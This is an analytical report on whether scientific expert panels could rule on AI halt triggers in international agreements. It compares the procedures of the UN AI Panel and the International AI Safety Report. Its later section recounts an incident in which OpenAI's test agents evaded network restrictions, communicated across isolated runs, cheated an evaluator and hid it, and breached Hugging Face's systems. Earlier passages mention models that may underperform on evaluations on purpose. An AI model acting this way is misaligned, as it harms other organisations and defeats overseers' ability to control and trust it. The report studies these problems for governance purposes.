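# Scientific expert panels as the body that rules on AI halt triggers

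## What would an expert panel have to rule on?

A capability trigger is a clause in an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) that requires developers to halt the training of new models once an AI system reaches a named capability. During training, a developer feeds a model very large amounts of data and adjusts its internal settings until it performs well. The halt may cover all training of frontier models, which are the most capable models of the day, or only part of it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, says efforts towards an international agreement to limit AI are still at a very early stage, so the triggers under discussion are proposals.

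A halt trigger works only if somebody can determine that an AI system has reached the specified capability. One candidate is a panel of scientists modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to governments on the state of climate science. AI already has two roughly similar bodies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). Both report on evidence, but neither has the power to order a halt.

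A halt clause might, for example, require training above a set scale to stop if a model "can carry out AI research without human help". Scale here means the computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a count, treating general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). The example clause would apply only to training runs above the set scale, and would stop them once a model had the named capability. It names AI research because a system that can do it could help to build its own successors. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one way in which progress before 2030 might accelerate dramatically.

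Most proposals avoid the question of capability and count computing operations instead. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend that choice in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They argue that the count is objective, that regulators can apply it before a dangerous ability appears, and that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but its drafters admit in the accompanying notes that they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, and that computing power is the proxy they have. A fixed ceiling also becomes less strict over time, because engineers keep learning to get better models out of less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore regularly convene an expert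 panel to revise the ceiling, guided by a broad set of capability tests, so experts would still have to judge capabilities.

### Measuring, ruling, ordering

Applying a halt clause involves three separate jobs: finding out what the model can do, deciding whether that meets the clause, and ordering the halt and making companies and governments obey it. The first is experimental work, and the third is an exercise of public power. The second is the ruling, a yes-or-no finding on whether the trigger has been met. People who talk about "letting the scientists decide" often treat all three as one job, although a treaty could easily give them to three different bodies.

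An expert panel would have to interpret the trigger's wording as well as the test results. Suppose the trigger is a clause that applies once a model can carry out AI research without human help. Evaluators give a model fifty research projects, each of which would keep a team at a leading AI company busy for a month, and the model completes forty. A person had to restart a crashed machine in six of those forty, and a person chose the question in all fifty. These figures are invented, but a real measurement would probably take a similar form, and two evaluators who accept every number could still disagree about whether the model meets the clause. Is choosing the question part of research? Does restarting a machine count as help? Would thirty completed projects have been enough, or are all fifty required? If the model succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the developer can run ten attempts, then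 in some sense it "can" do the project. More testing will not answer these questions, because they concern the meaning of the clause.

Drafters could remove the need for all these judgments by writing a clause that stops training if a model scores 90% on a named benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an agreed scoring rule. A clerk could then make the ruling. The drafters would still have exercised judgment, perhaps years earlier, when they picked the test and the number. Finke describes the same choice, in setting conditions for relaxing a limit on AI, as a trade-off between verifiability and accuracy. If nobody can dispute whether a condition has been met, it will generally be a worse guide to the risk itself.

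A halt trigger tied to a fixed benchmark score can quickly become outdated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its preliminary report of July 2026, records that the best result on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. If negotiators in early 2025 had set the trigger at 80% on FrontierMath, the halt would have come within eighteen months, whether or not models that good at mathematics were dangerous.

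A test score can also understate a model's dangerous abilities. The UN AI Panel warns that models may recognise when evaluators are testing them and might then lower their performance, on human instruction or of their own accord. A failed test is therefore evidence of safety only if the model performed as well as it could. This weakens an otherwise sensible rule of thumb from the researcher Luca Righetti, reported by Scholefield and colleagues, that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect. Righetti also argues that a model which passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is far from helping a novice to make a weapon.

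Righetti's remedy is to work backwards from a test that would convince policymakers and the public beyond dispute, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon. The equivalent for the example clause would be to give a model a budget and a computing cluster and see whether it produces a better model without human help. That test would be convincing, but running it would come close to doing what the clause exists to prevent.

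The parties can choose how much work to leave to the panel. If they write a benchmark clause, they hardly need a panel except to replace the benchmark when it is no longer useful. A clause like the example requires experts whose reading of messy results other states will accept, so the parties would face all the difficulties of using an expert panel.

### Rulings and assessments

The existing AI bodies produce assessments, which report on the state of the evidence and need not end in a yes or a no. Bengio and colleagues describe their report as a synthesis of existing research and make no specific policy recommendations. The UN AI Panel's work is meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and a disclaimer in its preliminary report says that the findings rest on broad consensus and that no member is expected to endorse every point.

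These terms are reasonable for an assessment, where "experts disagree" is a valid finding and often the most useful one, but a panel can't give that as a ruling. Under the example clause, if the panel adjourns without reaching a conclusion, training continues just as it would if the panel had answered no.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An assessment can simply report that uncertainty, but a panel would have to decide whether it met the halt trigger, and the decision would depend on the trigger's wording. The evidence probably falls short if the trigger requires that a model "can help a novice", but the same evidence is enough if the trigger requires only that "developers cannot rule out that it helps a novice".

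### Two ways to be wrong

A panel that must answer yes or no can err in two ways. A false halt occurs when the panel rules that the trigger is met but it is not. A missed crossing occurs when the trigger is met but the panel rules that it is not, or never rules.

There is some reason to treat a false halt as the less serious mistake, since training can start again. But Finke points out that an actor might use resources to keep a limit in place even after safe development had become possible, and that broad restrictions forgo any benefits the delayed systems would have brought. If a panel's first ruling to halt turned out to be wrong, it would also have a harder time getting a second one accepted, which may be the greater harm.

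If the panel misses a crossing, developers can continue past the point that the parties had marked as too dangerous. A later ruling can stop the next training run but cannot always undo the last one. Bengio and colleagues note in their discussion of open-weight models that nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once a developer has published them.

Which error the panel makes more often depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous before they can justify something like a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty proposals, want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety, as firms in other high-risk industries commonly must. Doubtful cases become missed crossings if the panel has to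 prove danger, and false halts if the developer has to prove safety. Miotti and Wasil concede that developers cannot currently meet the ideal form of their standard, which would require them to explain how a system reaches its conclusions. Applying that form strictly would therefore amount to an immediate halt.

### The evidence dilemma

Both AI bodies centre their reports on a problem of timing that they call the "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The UN AI Panel writes that governments need evidence to make consequential decisions, but the moment for deciding may have passed by the time they have it.

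The two statements are close, with one difference that matters for a halt. Bengio and colleagues give both sides of the dilemma a cost, and the costs line up fairly well with the false halt and the missed crossing. The UN AI Panel's wording dwells on lateness alone. A panel that took its bearings from the UN text would have a reason to rule early. One that took them from the AI Safety Report would have to weigh an early yes against a late one. (The fit is imperfect. A measure can fail for reasons other than bad timing, and a halt that comes early may still be a halt for a real capability.)

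A capability trigger is a partial answer to this dilemma. The parties agree in advance what they will do if the capability appears, which saves the months or years they would otherwise spend arguing about policy after the evidence arrived. The remaining delay comes from measuring the capability and ruling on whether it has appeared, and any pressure from people who want a different answer will fall on those same steps. The UN AI Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists better tests, methods for inspecting the inside of a model, and monitoring after release among the responses. These improve the measuring but don't help an expert panel interpret the trigger clause.

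### Why scientists?

The most obvious reason to turn to scientists is that the people who now hold the evidence have a stake in the answer. The UN AI Panel observes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that pass certain risk thresholds, but that they define those thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Developers also largely design the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model on their own, so a government that distrusts both the companies and their home country has nobody to ask for an assessment.

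Climate policy offers a precedent for expert panels on AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who argue that shared scientific understanding was a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity, and they single out the UN's panel and the AI Safety Report as the two most promising efforts to build it for AI. The review describes these efforts as producing reports. In their own proposed treaty, Scholefield and colleagues give the authority to pause development to an international network of government AI safety institutes. The climate precedent is therefore a good argument for having expert panels assess the science, but a weaker one for having them rule on whether to halt development.

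Finke considers a council of experts whose approval states would need before relaxing a limit on AI. He expects trouble if the council has to judge how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. States and the council may weigh mass unemployment differently against rogue AI systems, and states may be more or less cautious than the experts, so signatories would see the council's verdict as a limit on their sovereignty. He suggests that the parties could instead give the council narrower questions that they already regard as central. The example clause does this by having the panel decide whether a model can do research unaided. That is a much smaller question than whether it is safe to continue, which the parties settled when they signed. The panel's own caution would still affect how much evidence it requires, but it would matter less.

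A proposal can also rely on scientific agreement without giving any institution the job of judging it. On 22 October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human abilities, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, organised the statement. The institute's release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives the full text, which also requires strong public support. The statement does not specify who would certify that the consensus exists, or set a figure for "broad".

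That omission would matter less if the default were different. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the ban holds until scientists agree, so it would stay in place indefinitely if they remained divided. Under the example clause, training continues until a panel finds that the capability has arrived, so the same disagreement would let training continue. In either arrangement, whoever had the job of declaring consensus would hold most of the power.

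Officials have since moved closer to the question. In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of identifying when more powerful systems may need stronger safeguards and warned that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for most of that year.

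allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's proposed contents, which include common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". The list includes no capability trigger and does not assign the oversight to a particular body. A day later, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council that the UN AI Panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. He described independent oversight as something states still had to build.

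## How do the two international AI assessment bodies work?

The independent oversight Guterres wants does not exist yet, so anyone seeking a panel to apply a halt trigger will look first at the two bodies that already assess AI for governments. Neither was designed to make rulings, but their procedures still matter because treaty parties who gave one of them that job would also adopt its way of choosing experts and settling arguments.

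### The AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, according to the report's notice. The principles in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair most of the authority in the original procedure. The chair picks the writers and a group of senior advisers, and has the final decision on the report's scope and content, down to the wording.

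Governments take part as advisers. Each nation at Bletchley could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, and so could the UN. Australia's representative for the 2026 edition was Liming Zhu, a research director at the country's national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The advisers should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared, and they comment on drafts. A secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the edits.

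If the advisers disagree about a passage, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides, so a government's nominee cannot block a passage. The advisers then see a near-final version, and any who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

This procedure always produces an answer because one person can always supply it, which is fine for an assessment. But it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing letting one person chosen by a single government, whoever it was, have the last word on whether American and Chinese companies must stop training. A dissenting footnote helps readers of an assessment see where experts differ, but after a yes ruling it would mostly give the losing side an expert to quote.

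The report's rule against policy recommendations comes from the 2024 principles, which also let the writers cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly. Any body that ruled on a newly trained model would need the same freedom, since journals would rarely have published anything about that model yet.

The UK government wrote these procedures for the first report only and called for a review before any later one. Bengio and colleagues describe a somewhat different arrangement for the 2026 edition, in which the writing team, more than thirty people led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. The chair still has ultimate responsibility, and it is not clear what would happen if he and the writers disagreed over a sentence.

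Outside specialists read early drafts of the 2026 edition. A consolidated draft then went to the government nominees, the senior advisers, and representatives of civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate. The government nominees gave "technical feedback only" and endorsed no policy. If the same team had to rule on whether a model had met a halt trigger, somebody would need to decide whether the model's developer could see the draft ruling and contest it.

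Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped subjects covered in the 2025 edition, such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN AI Panel's broader work. The narrower scope brings the report closer to the kind of question a panel would have to answer when ruling on a capability trigger.

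The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although the 2025 edition had listed the US Department of Commerce as a participant. Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed the refusal and said that American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. Their reasons remain unclear. The refusal had little effect on the report, because the writers can publish without any government's signature. It would matter more for a halt, which would have to bind American companies.

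### What states allowed the UN AI Panel to do

Costa Rica and Spain led the intergovernmental negotiations that created the UN AI Panel, a process that The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous". The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025.

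The resolution gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI the job of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Panel must produce one non-prescriptive summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a Panel press release of 21 September 2026, announced the first brief. The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. Its co-chairs also hear states' views in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

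Earlier proposals went further than the resolution. In a negotiating paper from February 2025, the UN (2025) suggested a panel that would scan the horizon and "offer early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", with a selection committee to oversee the choice of members. The resolution includes none of this. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel still calls it an "early-warning system", though the closest power in the Panel's terms is the freedom to issue a brief.

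Negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI. A June 2025 draft for the UN General Assembly mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states promised to create the Panel. A 24 June draft limited the resolution itself to that domain. By 17 July, the draft applied the limit to the Panel's own activities, and that wording survived almost unchanged.

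The military exclusion would leave a large gap in a halt clause. The UN AI Panel already treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain. If a defence ministry trained a model that could carry out AI research without human help, the Panel could not assess it, even though it could assess a civilian model with the same ability. A company with a defence contract might also argue that its model was military.

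### Forty members and a contested vote

The Secretary-General runs an open call for members and recommends forty names, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first term, according to the UN. The Inquirer reported that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applicants.

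At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Bengio therefore has a leading role in both bodies. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers on the 2026 AI Safety Report. Some overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be. The overlap would also make it awkward to let a developer appeal from one body to the other.

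The General Assembly held a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026 at the request of the United States. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. According to the Inquirer, its delegate said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to the influence of authoritarian regimes, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

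The Panel only writes reports, so no country was ceding authority over AI to it. Since Washington objected anyway, it would presumably object more strongly to a body whose findings could stop American companies from training models. However, the United States had let the founding resolution pass by consensus six months earlier, and two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel in their personal capacity. Ukraine supported the Panel but had a narrower complaint about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Governments evidently still ask who nominated the members, even though members formally serve as individuals.

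### The quarrel over independence

Before the vote, negotiators argued about how far to keep governments away from the Panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, describes the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a limited channel through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

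The richer countries got most of what they wanted. Panel members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, and the UN states that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". In the IPCC, by contrast, governments help define the questions and must approve the summaries for policymakers.

Still, the developing countries had a reasonable case. Oweke describes a trade-off in which too much government involvement damages scientific credibility and too little can make the findings irrelevant to policy. A ruling, unlike an assessment, fails if governments ignore it, and a state that had no part in choosing the panel, framing the question or checking the text has an easy excuse to do so.

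Almost everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke counts four members out of forty whose main job is at a big US technology firm. Ahmed has since reported links between the Panel and funders of AI companies (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026).

States also wanted some distance from the UN, whose agencies compete for AI work. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to place the secretariat in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the resolution instead asks the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. To keep officials from steering the text, the staff who help draft it answer to the Panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administrative matters.

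### A panel without a rulebook

The resolution provides for two co-chairs, up to three vice-chairs and whatever working groups the UN AI Panel needs. It contains no voting rule, quorum, definition of consensus or procedure for reviewing drafts. Oweke says these are missing because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of political expediency. A plenary of member states sets the rules for the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, but the Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write and apply their own. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published any.

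The Panel wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting, holding a three-day in-person plenary and more than sixty virtual meetings. Its account of the process mentions no outside review before publication and presents the text as a basis for wider consultation with external experts. That is a weaker check than the AI Safety Report had, although a first report on a three-month timetable could hardly have had the same one.

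Within a week, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* that the Panel had smoothed over disagreement it was meant to document. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so this was not hostility to the idea. The paper quotes the Panel as noting only that "no member endorses every point". The actual disclaimer is milder, saying that no member "is expected to endorse" every point, which leaves open that some do.

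The criticism that the Panel smooths over uncertainty and disagreement is about half right. The Panel lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and the wider economy, and it notes that experts dispute how far AI was behind some recent cases of alleged election interference. But it does not report any disagreement among its own members, so readers cannot tell a finding that all forty hold firmly from one that a third of them merely tolerated. The 2024 principles for the AI Safety Report at least allow dissent to be recorded in a footnote.

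Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, including the threshold for consensus and how it treats minority views. They also object that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in technology wealth) but doesn't disclose amounts or conditions, and that it has published no declarations of interest for individual members. They say none of this is evidence of capture. But itemised declarations would be close to a minimum for a body that might one day rule against a particular company, because the company's lawyers would ask for them immediately.

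They also object that the Panel relies heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent" evidence for its claims about capabilities, despite its own warning about developers who test their own systems. One of their examples is the estimate of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. This is not the best example, since the estimate comes from METR, an evaluation organisation that is not a developer. But the general point holds, because a panel that may only synthesise existing research has to work with whatever the companies and a few evaluators have chosen to measure.

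A week later, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized the Panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". He traces official definitions back to 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still referred to "human-defined objectives". He argues that the Panel's version leaves out the developers, and that focusing on what a system can do draws attention away from who built it to do that. This is a fair complaint about a general report on AI, but it has less force against a capability trigger, because the parties would have deliberately chosen to ask only what the system can do and would have put the duty to stop on the developer.

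The table sets the two procedures side by side.

| | AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Governments at Bletchley asked for it; Britain commissioned the chair | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
| Who chooses the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members; the Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes | A team of more than 30 under the chair | The members, with help from UN drafting staff |
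| Who reviews | Outside specialists, government nominees, senior advisers, industry and civil society | No outside reviewers named for the preliminary report; consultation to follow |
| Who has the last word | The chair under the 2024 principles; the writers jointly, under the chair, in 2026 | The Panel, by a "broad consensus" that it has not defined |
| Where dissent goes | A footnote or appendix, under the 2024 principles | A general disclaimer |
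| What is off limits | Policy recommendations | Policy prescriptions and military AI |
| US position | Declined to back the 2026 edition | Voted against the appointments |

### Measuring, ruling or ordering?

Neither body could do the measuring that a halt clause needs, because both work from existing research and neither has a mandate to test models itself or demand access to them. They could help whoever made the ruling by gathering and comparing evaluators' results. Neither has the power to order a halt, and the UN says the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

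Whether either body could rule on a halt trigger is less clear. "This model can carry out AI research without human help" is a factual statement about a capability, and either body could already publish it. The UN AI Panel could do so in a thematic brief. If a treaty then made that statement the trigger for a halt, one could argue that the treaty, not the Panel, had prescribed the halt.

The states that set up the Panel would probably reject this argument, even though it works in principle. They agreed to a body that informs them, and a finding that automatically stops training at a named company is hard to tell apart from a regulatory decision. Members would also know what a finding would trigger while they were drafting it. Nothing obliges either body to answer. The Panel issues briefs "as it deems necessary", so it could publish nothing on a hard case, and under the example clause training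 would continue.

Under their present terms, either body could supply a finding for somebody else to turn into a ruling, but neither could be relied on to rule. The AI Safety Report has a way to settle a split among its experts, but it rests on the authority of a chair whom one government commissioned. The UN AI Panel has the General Assembly's backing but no published way to settle a split.

States could change these terms. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's mandate in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The Panel has written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The AI Safety Report's terms would be formally easier to change, since its founding principles already call for their own revision.

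## What happened when the UN AI Panel assessed a live incident?

In September 2026, the UN AI Panel devoted its first thematic brief to a still-disputed incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company. No international AI panel had judged a current, disputed event before, so the brief is the closest thing to a trial run for a body that would rule on halt triggers.

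### The incident

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers what OpenAI's AI agents did between May and July 2026, when the company was training and testing them on cybersecurity problems. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps on a user's behalf. With no human directing the individual steps, the agents got past network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data.

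Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The damage Hugging Face disclosed was modest by comparison. Scientific American reported that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models, but it was still checking whether the breach affected partner or customer data.

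The facts came out in stages. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed at a security conference in early August that the agents had spent weeks exploiting its own testing infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August. The Panel released its brief 26 days later, on 21 September, which was 62 days after OpenAI's initial confirmation.

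### Where the evidence came from

The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, and published research. It calls METR's investigation independent, which is partly fair, but OpenAI had engaged METR. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that a US House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. OpenAI then brought in METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, to assess how the models had behaved. METR said its review would be brief and would answer specific questions rather than search fully for root causes.

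The Panel therefore learned about events inside OpenAI only from OpenAI or from reviewers OpenAI had let in. Hugging Face's disclosures offered some check, since Hugging Face, as the victim of the break-in, had little reason to protect OpenAI, but it could see only its own side of the incident.

Critics of the July report had complained that the Panel relied on developers' own evidence, including in the flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. The complaint has less force here because OpenAI was admitting a failure rather than advertising a test score. But a panel with the power to halt training could not count on such candour, because a company would have a strong reason to disclose less if it expected disclosure to stop its training.

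### Findings without a forecast

The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer in a real system.

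The Panel drew an ordinary immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity and safeguards that lag behind capabilities. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they have recognised and hide what they have done. Developers reward agents for success during training, and an agent may learn to collect the reward without doing the job (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). The Panel also observed that AI failures can cross company and national borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. These observations are a good argument for having an international body look at incidents at all.

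The Panel did not estimate the probability of a severe loss of control or say when one might occur. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, but made no recommendations. It cautioned that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that humans will keep control of more capable ones.

News coverage lost much of this restraint. Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, reported that the Panel had "called for" protected channels for whistleblowers, AI-based monitoring and emergency measures to shut systems down. Wright also attributed to the Panel the view that any safeguards built today will soon be obsolete, although the Panel had left open whether such safeguards would work. The Panel was partly to blame, because it concluded that risk management "requires far greater attention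 and resources", which most readers would take as advice, and its press release announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Even the UN's news service opened its story, which Global Issues republished, with the Panel calling for better safeguards.

Some members took a calmer tone on the day of publication. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the Panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She was responding to recent public warnings of human extinction, not to the brief. At the same event, co-chair Ressa complained that people had long treated AI risk as either certain doom or nothing at all, and her co-chair, Bengio, distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only reasonably infer, where experts still disagree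 (Chen, 2026, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, *Global Times*).

Bengio's distinction between what scientists can know (that agents broke into a company's systems) and what they can only infer (that more capable agents would escape human control altogether) is useful for anyone drafting a halt trigger. The Panel could agree on a text partly because it kept these apart, and it would probably have split over a clause that required the inference.

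### An advance unedited version

The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a document it releases before it has finished editing it. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports that the Panel did this so that world leaders would have the text while they were in New York for the General Assembly. The Panel promised to post updated versions on the same page and list the earlier ones there.

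This is a sensible way to publish an assessment quickly, but it would need some adjustment for a ruling. A company that had to stop training on 21 September would want to know whether a corrected version in October could lift the halt, and rival governments would search the two versions for differences. A treaty would have to specify which version counts and what sort of correction can reopen the question.

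### Misalignment or misconduct?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published the strongest objection two weeks later, in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They had also attacked the Panel's preliminary report. They argue that the Panel treated a familiar failure of security and oversight as a technical mystery about AI.

Tucker and colleagues argue that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do. They say that if a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any norms, harmful shortcuts are the logical way to reach it. They think the useful questions are who built and deployed the system, and what incentives they had to skimp on security. They also ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated the problem as specific to agents. They think the Panel had no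 need to bring in catastrophic risk, which scientists dispute, because a company's liability for its own misconduct is reason enough to act.

The Panel addresses corporate responsibility and treats catastrophe as uncertain, and some of the wording its critics quote counts against them. The Panel explains that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, which it traces to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". It discusses civil liability as an established way to make those responsible pay for unsafe activity, but lists three difficulties in applying it to advanced AI: proving causation, deciding what reasonable care means, and covering losses too large for one firm. It also reports that experts disagree about extinction and that nobody has a reliable estimate of its likelihood.

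The critics have a stronger case about tone. The Panel wrote in its press release that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" but did not say who overlooked them. Salvaggio had made a similar complaint about the July report. Another passage of the brief describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. That attributes a motive to them, and the disclaimer about shorthand doesn't really cover it. Tucker and colleagues point out that an agent's written reasoning is text that its training made plausible, so readers should be wary of treating it as a confession. They also assert that such systems categorically have no intentions, which the incident cannot establish.

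The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. The Panel defines misaligned agents as those that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions, and OpenAI presumably did not intend its agents to break into another company. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the episode a textbook case of misalignment because the agents tried to succeed at their task in ways their creators did not intend. Tucker and colleagues describe almost the same mechanism but call it corporate misbehaviour, and both descriptions can be right. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up. He also said the models under test had become powerful enough for a failed evaluation to affect real systems.

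Under a capability trigger, a panel could avoid deciding who was to blame, since careless security does not make an agent any less capable. But blame would matter once people discussed the remedy. A developer in OpenAI's position could say that it needed better security rather than a halt, which would be a decent argument if the critics' account of the incident is right.

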